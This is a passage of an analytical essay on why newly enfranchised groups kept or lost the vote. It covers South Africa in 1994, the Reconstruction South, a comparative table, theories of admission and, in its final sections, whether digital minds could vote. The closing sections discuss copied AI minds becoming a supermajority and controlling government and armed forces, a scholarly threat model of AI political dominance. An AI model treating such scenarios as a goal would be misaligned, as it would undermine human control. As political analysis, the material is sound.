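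South Africa's settlement limited what a majority could do, which made it acceptable to people who were about to lose every national election but also held back land reform for the people who won. The government had planned to transfer 30 percent of white-owned farmland within five years and transferred around 1 percent. In 2021 the ANC tried to amend the constitution to allow the state to take land without compensation, but fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

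### The killing before the vote

South Africa's transition was violent. By the usual estimate, about 14,000 people died in political violence between Mandela's release and the election of April 1994, more than twice as many as in the second half of the 1980s.

Most of the dead were Black. Supporters of the ANC fought supporters of the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, in Natal and in the townships around Johannesburg. In June 1992 Inkatha supporters from a workers' hostel killed 45 people in the township of Boipatong, and the ANC broke off talks. An official inquiry later found that senior police officers had secretly armed Inkatha. How much of the fighting the security forces caused is still in dispute, but members of the apartheid state were clearly trying to weaken the party that was about to defeat them in the election.

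White opponents of the settlement also used violence. In April 1993 a far-right immigrant murdered Chris Hani, the most popular ANC leader after Mandela, with a gun that a Conservative Party politician had supplied. Bombs set by white extremists killed about twenty people in the days around the election.

The most dangerous opponent was Constand Viljoen, a retired head of the armed forces who could have raised thousands of trained men. In March 1994 armed white militants drove into Bophuthatswana, a nominally independent territory that apartheid had created for Black Africans, to prop up its ruler. The expedition collapsed, and a local policeman shot three of the militants in front of journalists. Viljoen then registered a party for the election. The ANC had agreed to discuss an Afrikaner homeland, and although the homeland never came about, the talks gave him a reason to compete for votes.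 Inkatha joined only a week before polling, so officials had to add its name to the printed ballots with stickers.

### How South Africans voted in 1994

About 19.5 million people voted.

| Party | Share of vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| African National Congress | 62.6% | 252 |
| National Party | 20.4% | 82 |
| Inkatha Freedom Party | 10.5% | 43 |
| Freedom Front (Viljoen) | 2.2% | 9 |
| Democratic Party | 1.7% | 7 |
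| Pan Africanist Congress | 1.2% | 5 |
| African Christian Democratic Party | 0.5% | 2 |

Officials did not record votes by race, so estimates rest on surveys and results from segregated neighbourhoods. These estimates suggest that roughly four in five Black African voters chose the ANC and most of the rest chose Inkatha. About two-thirds of white voters chose the National Party and perhaps 3 percent chose the ANC.

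If white voters cast 15 percent of the ballots, about 73 percent of everyone else must have supported the ANC. The newcomers therefore raised the party's share by *n*(*d* − *h*), which is 85 percent of the 70-point gap between their support and white voters' support, or about 60 points. By comparison, Black men's votes raised support for Virginia's convention by 44 points in 1867.

The new voters were even less united than that sum suggests. About two-thirds of Coloured voters supported the National Party, which had taken away their vote and forced many of them out of their homes. In the Western Cape, where Coloured people were a majority, the party won 53 percent of the vote to the ANC's 33 percent and took control of the provincial government. Many Coloured people shared the Afrikaans language and a church with the party's white supporters. Apartheid had also favoured them over Black Africans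 for jobs and housing in the region, and the National Party campaigned on the fear that they would lose that advantage under an ANC government. A slight majority of Indian voters also seem to have supported the National Party.

Without those votes the National Party would have fallen well short of 80 seats. It won 82, which made de Klerk a deputy president. The ANC missed the two-thirds majority that would have let it write the final constitution alone, and Mandela later said he was relieved. Inkatha narrowly won KwaZulu-Natal after a chaotic count in which the parties accepted doubtful figures to avoid more fighting. De Klerk took his party out of the government in 1996, three years early, with little consequence. White voters moved to the Democratic Party, later the Democratic Alliance, and what remained of the National Party joined the ANC.

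### The end of the ANC majority

The ANC won every national election for thirty years, reaching almost 70 percent of the vote in 2004. In 2024 it fell to 40 percent and 159 seats. It received 6.5 million votes, down from 10 million in 2019, as years of corruption, unemployment and power cuts drove its supporters away. Many of them followed former president Jacob Zuma, whom the ANC had forced from office in 2018, to a new party that won nearly 15 percent, while others did not vote.

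The ANC stayed in power by forming a coalition with several smaller parties and the Democratic Alliance, which most white voters support. Black South Africans broke up the bloc by dividing among themselves, perhaps partly because no serious party now threatens their right to vote. White voters had little to do with the split. In the American South, the two parties are still fighting over voting law. In Georgia, about nine in ten Black men voted for the Democratic candidate for governor in 2026, up from about three-quarters for the party's presidential candidate two years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Black voters help propel Democrats, including history makers, in sweeping midterm victories* (2026).

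## What separated peaceful admission from backlash

Black Southerners voted nearly as a bloc after 1867 and again after 1965. They lost the vote the first time and kept it the second, so bloc voting alone cannot explain the different outcomes. The table compares ten groups on eight factors that might explain them. One group is Black men in the Northern states, most of whom gained the vote in 1870 through the Fifteenth Amendment. They supported the same party as Black Southerners at the time but never lost the vote.

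| Group | Share of voters | Local majorities | How united | What existing voters stood to lose | Who enacted it | Could existing parties win them? | Everyday ties | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American women, 1920 | About 38% of votes by 1928 | None | Divided much as men did | Very little | Congress and state legislatures | Yes | Shared homes | Good for white women, almost none for Black Southern women | Kept, except by most Black women in the South |
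| German women, 1918 | Just over half | No separate territory | Divided, with a Catholic lean | Some of the left's seats | Revolutionary government | Yes | Shared homes | Ordinary officials | Kept until dictatorship ended free elections |
| British working men, 1867–1918 | About half in 1868, more later | Many towns | Divided, perhaps a third Conservative | Control of Parliament, eventually | Parliament, in stages | Yes | Work and church, separate homes | Ordinary courts, secret ballot from 1872 | Kept |
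| Black Southern men, 1867 | Just over half in ten states | Five states, many counties | Almost unanimous | Office, control of labour, low taxes, racial rank | Congress, against most local white voters | Republicans, rarely Democrats | Work, under white employers | Army until 1877 | Lost by violence, then law |
| Northern Black men, 1870 | About 2% | Rare | Mostly Republican | Some close elections | Congress and the states | Republicans, sometimes Democrats | Towns and work, many separate schools | Federal law, unevenly applied | Kept |
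| Irish freeholders, 1793 | Most county voters | Most counties | With landlords, then against many of them | Landlords' control of seats | Irish parliament, under British pressure | Through landlords, until the 1820s | Landlord and tenant | None | Lost by law, 1829 |
| Indian Tamils in Ceylon, 1931 | 12% of residents | Nearly, in several hill districts | Mostly their own party or the left | Hill seats, a secure government | British colonial rulers | The left, not the governing party | Few outside the estates | Courts upheld removal | Lost by law, 1948–49 |
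| Non-citizens in Estonia, 1993 | Perhaps 5% of local votes | Strong in the north-east | Mostly Centre Party | Influence in some towns | Estonia's constitution | Centre Party | Shared towns, often separate schools | Court upheld removal | Lost by law, 2025 |
| Black Southerners, 1965 | Minority in every state | Many counties | About 90% Democratic | Local offices | Congress | Mainly Democrats | Work, separate neighbourhoods | Federal, strong until 2013 | Kept, but white voters changed party |
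| South Africans other than white, 1994 | About 85% | Almost everywhere | Black Africans mostly ANC, others divided | Control of government | White government, by negotiation | National Party won most Coloured voters | Work, separate neighbourhoods | New constitution and their own majority | Kept |

### Numbers and unity

A group's size does little to explain whether it kept the vote. Non-citizens in Estonia cast perhaps one local vote in twenty and lost the right, while South Africa's new voters cast most of the ballots and kept it. Local strength is a slightly better guide, since all four groups that lost the vote were strong in particular places. But so were British working men and Black Southerners after 1965, who kept it.

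All four groups that lost the vote had also mostly voted together, though the Irish freeholders voted first for their landlords and then against them. Northern Black men, Black Southerners after 1965 and Black Africans in South Africa also voted together, but they kept the vote. Groups that vote together seem more likely to lose the vote than divided groups, but many keep it.

None of the ten groups in the table divided its votes among the parties and then lost the vote while others kept it. German women lost free elections along with German men. Outside the table, the nearest exception is New Jersey. Its constitution of 1776 gave the vote to inhabitants with £50 of property, who included some widows and unmarried women. In 1807 the legislature restricted voting to white men. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, thinks New Jersey had included women by mistake, though he cites two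 historians who disagree. Nobody recorded how these women voted, so we don't know whether they divided among the parties.

Poor white men in the South around 1900 are a clearer exception. Some supported the Democrats and others their opponents, and poll taxes stopped many men on both sides from voting. Politicians have less reason to target a group whose votes are split among the parties, but the split does not protect the group from a law aimed mainly at someone else.

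### What existing voters stood to lose

The formula *n*(*d* − *h*) also measures the incentive to take a vote away. Black men raised the Republican position's share in Virginia by 44 points in 1867, so removing them would have lowered it by the same amount. Removing women in 1928 would have lowered the Republican share by only about 1.5 points in the ten states that Corder and Wolbrecht studied, which would have given the party's opponents little reason to try.

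This fits the history of poorer white men in the United States too. According to Facing South (2002), states could relax their voting rules early because the people property owners feared most would not benefit. Slaves were not going to get the vote, and there were still few industrial workers.

A group with little power to change election results could still face backlash. Estonia's non-citizens could shift the national result by less than 2.5 points. Free Black men had voted in several mid-Atlantic and New England states in the early 1800s, but by 1840 only four New England states gave them the vote on equal terms. The number of free Black residents in a district did not predict how its legislator voted on Black suffrage. Opposition was stronger in districts where more people were enslaved, including Northern ones. White voters there were defending slavery and their own social rank, which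 an election forecast would not have measured.

South Africa is hard to explain by stakes alone, because white voters gave up control of the government. The usual explanation is that they kept their property, their pensions and a share in the cabinet. That helps explain why they agreed to the election, but it explains less well why nobody reversed it. Most white planters in the American South also kept their land after 1865, and they still supported a violent campaign against Black voters.

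### Who granted the vote and who defended it

Outsiders played a large part in three of the four enfranchisements that failed. Congress enfranchised Black Southerners, British ministers pressed the Irish parliament to give Catholics the vote, and colonial rulers introduced universal suffrage in Ceylon. These cases might suggest that a vote imposed from outside does not last.

Women's suffrage is strong evidence against that conclusion. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, calculates that a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage in 28 percent of the countries that adopted it. Japanese women gained the vote under American occupation in 1945 and still have it. Congress imposed the Voting Rights Act on the South in 1965, over the objections of most Southern politicians.

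Continued protection of new voters matters more than where the law came from. After 1965, US federal officials could block new obstacles to voting before they took effect, a power they kept for nearly fifty years. During Reconstruction, the army withdrew within a decade. Downs and Masur (2023) write that by the 1890s politicians "did not or could not stop" the people who were disenfranchising Black Southerners. In Ceylon, Parliament passed the first of the laws that took the vote from most Indian Tamils in the year of independence, when Britain could no longer prevent it.

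A useful test of which groups will lose the vote must rely on facts known beforehand, such as how many seats the newcomers could win in the body that makes voting law. Otherwise it risks being circular. "Groups lose the vote when nobody stops their opponents from taking it" is true of every case and predicts nothing. Judged by seats, the Irish, Tamil and Estonian groups were all clearly at risk. Black Southerners in 1867 did not seem to be, because they had majorities in several states, so seats were a poor guide where opponents were prepared to use force.

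### Parties and everyday ties

Parliament disenfranchised the Irish freeholders in 1829, three years after many of them had voted against their landlords' candidates. Their numbers and poverty had hardly changed in that time, but the landlords could no longer count on their votes.

In other places too, newcomers became likely to lose the vote when the party strong enough to take it away got few of their votes. Ceylon's governing party won few estate votes. Southern Democrats tried to win Black votes in 1868 with barbecues and Black speakers, then gave up. In Britain, by contrast, the Conservatives soon depended on working men for their majorities. In Germany, women's suffrage hurt the Social Democrats, but even they had many women voters to lose. Ziblatt's work on conservative parties also suggests that a party has less reason to change the new rules if it can win under them.

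It is harder to tell whether living with existing voters protected new ones. None of the four groups that lost the vote shared homes with existing voters, but the only groups in the table that did were women, who also had the same mixture of classes, religions and regions as men. Shared homes or any of these similarities could explain why women kept the vote. Shared homes were not necessary, since British working men did not live with their employers and kept the vote anyway. Daily contact alone did not protect new voters, because Irish tenants and Black sharecroppers dealt with landowners constantly, and the landowners used that contact to threaten them.

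### Did the bloc or the violence come first?

*How the Black Vote Became a Monolith*, History News Network's excerpt from a New York Times article, argues that exclusion produced Black Southerners' political unity. On this account, both parties in a healthy democracy would have competed for the freed people's votes, and the bloc would have broken up as voters found politicians who shared their views. Instead, white segregationists meant to subjugate them, so Black voters had to stay together.

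The rival explanation is that Black voters met violence because they voted as a bloc. In many Southern counties, Democrats faced opponents who could count on half the vote or more before the campaign began. On this view, Democrats turned to violence because persuasion had failed and they had no other way to win, so Black voters would have met less violence if they had split their votes between the parties.

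The order of events supports the first explanation of where the bloc came from. Black Virginians were already voting almost unanimously in October 1867, before the Klan spread across the South, so its terror cannot have united them. But slavery and the Black Codes had come earlier, and leading Democrats already opposed letting Black men vote. White violence also began before Black men had cast any ballots. In May 1866, white mobs and policemen in Memphis killed 46 Black people. That July, a mob in New Orleans killed dozens of people, most of them Black, at a meeting about extending the vote to Black men. Fear of a future bloc may have contributed to the New Orleans attack.

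The rival explanation better predicts where violence grew once Black men could vote. In Louisiana in 1868, Republican votes nearly disappeared in parishes the party had recently won by large margins. In Mississippi in 1875, Democrats organised armed companies to take back a legislature they had lost.

### Northern Black voters

We can test both explanations in the North, where Black people were only about 2 percent of the population. If Black men cast 2 percent of a state's votes and gave 90 percent of them to the Republicans, while everyone else split evenly, they would have raised the party's share by 0.8 points. They could decide a close race for governor but not control a legislature.

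Exclusion does not seem to explain the bloc, since Northern Black men faced less of it and most still voted together. According to *We Will Be Satisfied With Nothing Less*, a history of the Northern campaign for equal rights, the vast majority supported the Republicans in the 1870s. They were grateful for the rights the party had secured and afraid that the Democrats would remove them. Frederick Douglass, the most prominent Black leader of the time, warned in 1871 that Black people would lose every right they had won on the day the Democrats regained the government.

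Douglass's warning shows why the test is imperfect. An Ohio Democrat belonged to the same national party as the men attacking Black voters in Mississippi, so a Black voter in Ohio had reason to see him as a threat. In his review of Lawrence Grossman's *The Democratic Party and The Negro*, Kousser describes how the Democrats tried to win Black votes in the North between 1868 and 1892 while leaving Southern Democrats free to repress Black people at home.

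Some Northern Black voters responded to what the parties offered. In 1877 they helped elect a Democrat as Philadelphia's city controller because Republicans had refused to give Black people public jobs. In Connecticut that year, after Republicans declined to make Black battalions a regular part of the state militia, Black voters gave the Democrats their winning margins in Hartford and Bridgeport. The next year Ohio's Democrats, who wanted Black votes, repealed a law that had kept Black children out of public schools in places where few of them lived. These were exceptions to Black voters' strong loyalty to the Republicans, but they are what one would expect if that loyalty depended on how the parties treated them.

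The North had less violence than the South, as we would expect if Black voters were attacked mainly where they could win elections as a bloc. Northern Democrats still obstructed them. In 1870, election judges in Circleville, Ohio, refused Black voters' ballots, saying that the governor had never announced the Fifteenth Amendment. The worst attack came in Philadelphia in 1871, where a mob killed three Black men, including the activist Octavius Catto, and no court convicted anyone. Philadelphia had the largest Black population of any Northern city, which is consistent with the idea that attacks were more likely where there were more Black voters.

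In the South, a larger Black vote brought danger, but Northern Democrats never built a lasting campaign of terror, and by the 1880s both parties were courting Black voters in several Northern states. After the Supreme Court struck down the main part of the federal Civil Rights Act in 1883, eighteen state legislatures banned racial discrimination in public places, often with votes from both parties, according to *We Will Be Satisfied With Nothing Less*. States with larger Black populations tended to act sooner, though enforcement was poor because cases went to white juries and fines were small.

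The North differed from the South in other ways that could explain the contrast. It had no plantation owners who needed to control Black labour, and Republicans could win there with white votes. White Northerners were not enthusiastic about Black suffrage either. Cox, reviewing *Radical Republicans in the North*, concluded that supporting it was politically dangerous for Republicans, though not always devastating.

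### Alliances in Virginia and North Carolina

In two Southern states, Black voters found white allies after Reconstruction. William Mahone, a former slaveholder and Confederate general, founded Virginia's Readjuster Party to reduce, or "readjust", the debt the state had taken on before the war. According to the Library of Virginia, he brought together white Democrats, Republicans and Black voters. The party won the legislature in 1879 and every statewide office two years later.

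Black Virginians gained a great deal from the alliance. Civil War Memory's *Who Were The Readjusters?* (2006) reports that the number of Black teachers rose from 415 in 1879 to 1,588 in 1884, and Black pupils from 36,000 to 91,000. The Readjusters also repealed the poll tax as a condition of voting. Black voters followed a man who had fought for slavery once he offered them something, which supports the view that exclusion had kept them voting Republican as a bloc. But they mostly moved together, so the alliance does not show what would have happened if they had divided.

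The alliance also did not stop the violence. Danville was a majority-Black town where Readjusters were prominent on the council. In October 1883 white merchants and manufacturers there published a circular complaining of "injustice and humiliation" under the "radical or negro party" (reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Coalition Rule in Danville*). On 3 November, three days before the state election, four Black men and one white man died in a shooting. Armed white men then patrolled the streets and kept most Black residents from voting, according to Zinn Education Project's *Nov. 3, 1883*. The Democrats won two-thirds of both houses. Danville was probably not the only cause of Mahone's defeat, because the Democrats had by then accepted the debt settlement, which gave white Readjusters less reason to stay with him.

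North Carolina's Populists, most of them white farmers, and its largely Black Republican Party stayed separate but supported joint candidates, an arrangement known as Fusion. They won the legislature in 1894 and elected a Republican governor, Daniel Russell, in 1896. NCpedia describes the Wilmington coup of 1898 as the product of a long Democratic campaign to regain power. Many white men had voted for Fusion, but all the reported victims of the coup were Black, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *1898 Wilmington Coup*.

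Democrats attacked both alliances when these coalitions of Black and white voters were governing, and they used race to pull the white members away. Black voters were at risk because their side had won, and probably not because they kept apart from white voters.

The two explanations therefore describe different stages of the same conflict. Subjection gave Black Southerners a reason to unite, and unity made them strong enough to win. Their victories then gave Democrats a reason to attack, which gave Black voters still more reason to stay together. Democrats were better able to break this cycle because they could have competed for Black votes, as Mahone did, whereas Black voters could have divided only if many of them had supported a party that promised to disenfranchise them.

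### Theories of admission

The best-known theories of enfranchisement explain why rulers extend the vote, but not as much about what existing voters do afterwards. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) model a rich minority that holds power and a poor majority that could overthrow it. Each year, there is a probability *q* that revolution is a real threat. When it is, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the threat passes. Extending the vote is more convincing because it lets the poor majority set taxes every year.

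Let *T* be what a poor person gains from a year of redistribution, and β the weight people give to next year compared with this one. The vote is then worth *T*/(1 − β). The rulers' promise is worth *T* now and, on average, a fraction *q* of *T* in each later year, which adds up to *T* + β*qT*/(1 − β). With invented values of 0.9 for β and 0.1 for *q*, the vote is worth 10*T* and the promise only 1.9*T*. If *q* were 0.9, the promise would be worth 9.1*T*.

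A working class that is always ready to revolt may get money instead of the vote, because the rulers can never safely stop paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. Przeworski objects that Germany had already given men broad voting rights at unification. He also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that Bismarck's insurance schemes redistributed very little.

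Przeworski tested several theories with worldwide data going back to the first representative institutions. He found that poorer classes gained the vote in response to revolutionary threats, while women gained it mainly because parties expected to benefit, which agrees with Teele's argument. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) also supports the link between threat and reform, in Europe from 1820 to 1938. It used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened rulers felt.

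These theories fit Britain in 1867 and South Africa in the early 1990s reasonably well. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back, arguing in a footnote that excluding people becomes difficult once parties have formed. Przeworski sets aside reductions in the suffrage for lack of space and omits the United States because its states made their own rules. Southern Democrats accepted the difficulty of excluding people and evidently thought it worthwhile. A vote is a better guarantee than a promise only if it is harder to withdraw, and in the South that guarantee began to fail when federal pressure weakened.

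The threat theory suggests one way to predict whether a new group of voters will keep the vote. People who force their way into the electorate already have an organisation that can resist removal, while people admitted for someone else's reasons depend on those reasons lasting. Black South Africans, and Black Southerners in 1965, had mass movements behind them. The four groups that lost the vote had gained it largely through other people's decisions. The division is not clean, because nearly 180,000 Black men had served in the Union army and freed people had petitioned for the vote in 1865.

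### How firm the findings are

Eight factors, each reduced to yes or no, would allow 256 combinations, but the table has only ten cases, so several different explanations will fit them all. The cases are not independent either. The same Southern Democrats appear in several, and British governments were involved in two of the enfranchisements that failed.

The choice of cases also exaggerates the danger that new voters will lose the vote again. Four removals in ten cases is far above the normal rate, because historians pay more attention to votes that people fought over. Przeworski counts 158 extensions that lowered the voting age, and young voters have rarely lost the vote again. It is also easier to judge what existing voters "stood to lose" when we already know how they reacted.

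The best-supported finding is that a new group's vote lasts only if someone keeps defending it, either the newcomers themselves, if they are numerous and organised enough, or an outside authority that continues to enforce the law. This fits all ten cases, though the reasoning may still be circular. There is somewhat less evidence that newcomers are safer when a party able to disenfranchise them needs their support. Ireland is the strongest case for this, because the landlords lost control so soon before the law changed.

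New voters seem to face less backlash when they divide their vote, but the evidence comes almost entirely from women and British working men. Voting as a bloc adds to the danger mainly when the bloc can defeat people who are able to retaliate. Neither the size of the group nor whether outsiders enacted the extension predicts much alone. We cannot use these cases to separate the effect of sharing households with existing voters from that of dividing the vote, because every group that did the first also did the second.

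## What is known about digital voters

There are no digital voters to study, so anyone predicting how they would fare has to use indirect evidence, such as laws about AI, arguments over who belongs in an electorate, surveys of human opinion, and tests of today's AI systems.

### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, for example by owning property or being sued. Companies are legal persons but cannot vote, so legal personhood alone would not give a digital mind the vote. Still, a digital mind has little chance of gaining it while the law treats it as an object.

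Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (June 2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had passed or introduced such laws. Idaho's law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, is one short section that does not change the status of existing companies and municipalities.

| State | What the measure does | Latest known status |
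|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars personhood for AI, animals, objects and "environmental elements" | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood to AI and ten other categories | Law since 2024, under challenge in court |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Passed both chambers in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
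| Ohio | Classes AI as "nonsentient" | Pending in June 2026 |
| Missouri | Classes AI as "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law | Pending in June 2026 |
| South Carolina, Washington | Copy Utah's list of categories | Pending in June 2026 |

Reports conflict on whether Tennessee's bill became law. The Senate passed it 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and the governor had until about 8 May to sign or veto it. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among the bills he signed, but The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in late June. A Tennessee bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it, so this one is probably law.

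Some of the other pending bills have probably lapsed. The legislatures of Oklahoma, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington end their regular sessions by the end of May, so supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then. Ohio's legislature sits until December. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that the Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives.

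The lopsided votes are weak evidence of how legislators would treat a digital mind. Washington's bill followed a vote in Everett to give a river legal rights, and it lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on software. A legislator could agree with him about today's chatbots and still hesitate to deny rights to a convincing emulation of a dead colleague. The sponsor of Ohio's bill probably would not hesitate, since his certainty came from his belief that God made humans in his own image.

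None of these laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science, so The Regulatory Review objects that they settle the question permanently. They are not permanent, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary law, but a law can discourage research that it does not prohibit. After Congress barred the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 1996 from using certain funds to promote gun control, the agency's funding for gun research fell by 96 percent. In Utah, the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged the personhood law in court as a breach of the separation of powers.

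Governments elsewhere have made little more than symbolic gestures. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot named Sophia. The same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving advanced robots a form of "electronic" personality, but no such law followed.

### Who belongs in an electorate

Political philosophers have two main principles for deciding who should have a vote, and neither requires a voter to be human. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone subject to the resulting law.

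Taken literally, the all-affected principle would give the vote to far too many things. Governments regulate AI systems, so their decisions affect software that already pursues goals in a minimal sense. A virus pursues goals in that sense too. Supporters of the principle therefore have to say which interests count.

The philosopher Kim Angell counts only the interest in leading an autonomous life. An AI that could form and revise its own life plans might qualify, but young children would not, and the principle would seem to give their interests no weight. Another approach counts the interests of any being that can have experiences, which would include children, many animals and conscious AI. To avoid giving dogs a vote, this approach must also require that voters be able to take part in political decisions.

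The all-subjected principle gives a vote to everyone who is subject to the law. On the simplest reading, a being is subject to the law if the law recognises it as a legal person. Idaho could then exclude every digital mind by keeping its present law, which denies them legal personhood. This is a poor test of whether an electorate is fair, because lawmakers could exclude anyone by refusing to recognise them. It would also give a vote to a river that New Zealand has made a legal person.

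A more demanding reading draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that legal systems claim to be legitimate authorities. It requires a voter to be able to obey the law and to judge whether its claim to authority is justified. A 2017 study of Dutch traffic law found that self-driving cars would struggle to obey it because the rules conflict and are often vague, though today's language models handle vague rules much better. Judging legitimacy takes moral reasoning, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could do that or only imitate it.

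A plausible test combines the two principles by requiring a voter to have experiences, which give it interests to protect, and enough political judgement to use a vote. A digital mind that could suffer but understood no more than a mouse would deserve protection but not a vote. A program that reasoned expertly about law but felt nothing would fail the first requirement. A faithful emulation of an adult's brain would meet both requirements if it was conscious.

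### A mind without a say

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad imagine such an emulation, Emma, whom a company called OpenMind builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind comes to work much like an ordinary adult's. She has to live under society's rules but cannot vote, own property or make contracts on her own. OpenMind also prevents her from developing political views, to avoid angering customers. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful disenfranchisement, although Emma never had the vote. They argue that rational agents like her have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect them.

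OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good overall, and that it would not have created her on any other terms. Bradley and Saad answer that benefits don't cancel wrongs. Someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague cannot excuse the theft by pointing out that he once helped her get a raise. Likewise, a good life for one copy of Emma cannot make up for the mistreatment of another.

OpenMind might also say that restricting Emma prevents something worse, such as dangerous emulations taking control from humans. Bradley and Saad distrust this argument because people have often used it to excuse atrocities against outsiders. Their warning is fair, but the argument seems stronger for denying her the vote than for most of the other wrongs on their list, such as deceiving her or making her suffer. A vote gives its holder power over other people, so those people have a reason to care who gets one.

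OpenMind could also try to make Emma content without a vote. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would work, because Emma's values form gradually during training and nobody can fix them at the start. She should also be free to reflect on her values, and might then change her mind.

### Objections to digital voters

One objection to letting digital minds vote is that their opinions would belong to their makers. If a company could decide how its products vote, enfranchising them would give the company their votes. The philosopher Christian List holds that a sufficiently autonomous system is an agent in its own right, whoever built it. Humans also get many of their values from parents and schools, but a manufacturer might be able to choose its products' politics precisely, which parents cannot do with their children.

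Another objection is that a political community may favour its own members, as states already do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take this seriously but note that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression. They add that it might not exclude digital minds, because one that works as someone's assistant or adviser may have closer ties to the community than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

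People could also be wrong about which systems are conscious, because no available test can reliably tell. Giving votes to software that feels nothing would dilute the votes of everyone who has something at stake, and refusing votes to conscious minds capable of using them would exclude people, or beings very like people.

### Copying voters

Accepting Emma's claim still leaves the problem of rapid population growth, which no human group has posed on this scale. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers can copy software quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it. Population changes that would take humans centuries could take digital minds a fraction of one human lifetime. They argue that, under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds that formed an "enormous supermajority" would be entitled to political control, including control over taxes, benefits and property law.

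An example with invented figures shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and 100,000 digital ones, and the number of digital voters doubles every year. With equal turnout, digital voters would cast most of the votes after ten years and about nine in ten after thirteen.

Copies could decide elections much sooner if they voted alike. A party with 48 percent of the human vote would need only about four million digital voters, all voting for it, to reach half of the total vote. Reaching that number would take less than six years. In the formula *n*(*d* − *h*), copying increases *n*, and copying a mind with fixed opinions can also push *d* close to 0 or 100 percent.

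Growth could be much slower. Digital minds would need chips and electricity, and their owners would need a reason to pay for them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts. Their median forecast was that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. But welfare capacity doesn't measure the number of voters, which some of the experts observed could be hard to count because copies might merge their memories, move between computers or lie dormant for long periods.

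Ordinary voting rules would fit digital minds badly in other ways. A new copy could have an adult's mind on its first day, so a minimum age of 18, counted from creation, would exclude competent voters for years. Some minds might run thousands of times faster than a human brain, so the four years between elections could feel to them like several thousand years.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to split their vote with the copies. A person with 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. This rule would remove any political advantage from copying. But copies can grow apart, and one that had lived its own life for twenty years would still have only a thousandth of the vote of someone who had never been copied.

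Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that "reliably support any cause", they must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulation could mean quotas, or requiring creators to set aside enough money to support each new mind. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than similar minds created legally.

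Their claim is persuasive if makers can fix a mind's political loyalties. If they cannot, copying would still change the electorate, but nobody could buy an election just by buying voters. Regulation would have a drawback too, because governments would need to know what was running on private computers. A country that limited copying at home would also have to decide what to do about copies made abroad.

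### Dominance or separation

Some digital minds might not want the vote, since designers could make willing servants that are content to be owned and switched off. Others might want to run their own lives, particularly emulations of real people and companions whose buyers want an authentic relationship.

If people came to see these self-determining minds as conscious, they might willingly give them the vote, out of sympathy or a sense of justice. Courts might extend existing rights to them before any legislature had debated the matter, though the state personhood laws would make this harder. Digital voters could then outnumber humans and win control of the government, including its armed forces. Humans might still own powerful AI systems, but those systems would probably have no votes to offset those of the self-determining minds.

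Digital minds could govern badly for humans without being hostile or even having unusual values. Feeding and housing one person might take resources that could support a great many digital lives, so a digital majority with ordinary human values might see human welfare as a cause that takes a great many resources. Digital minds could also gain influence through more than their numbers, since one could be more devoted to a cause than any human and attract followers as a result.

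One way to avoid this is to give humans and digital minds separate jurisdictions, with each group holding all political power in its own. Humans might perhaps get Earth, and digital minds most of space. Digital minds could visit or work in human territory without voting there, much as most countries today let foreigners live and work there but not vote in national elections.

Separation would protect humans only while the stronger side respected the border. Digital minds might come to see the human jurisdiction as a small country wasting resources that others badly needed. Separation would also be hard to arrange at first, because early digital minds would probably run on machines inside human jurisdictions. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected companies to produce most digital minds, mainly in a few powerful countries such as the United States and China.

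Shulman and Bostrom think a bargain could still suit both humans and digital minds. If digital minds made the economy vastly richer, humans might do very well with 0.01 percent of its resources. The bargain would be hard to maintain once humans became a small minority. One option is to make most new digital minds want to keep it. But designing future voters to agree to the terms raises the same worry as designing them to vote for a particular party, even if the purpose is more respectable.

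### What people expect and what they say they want

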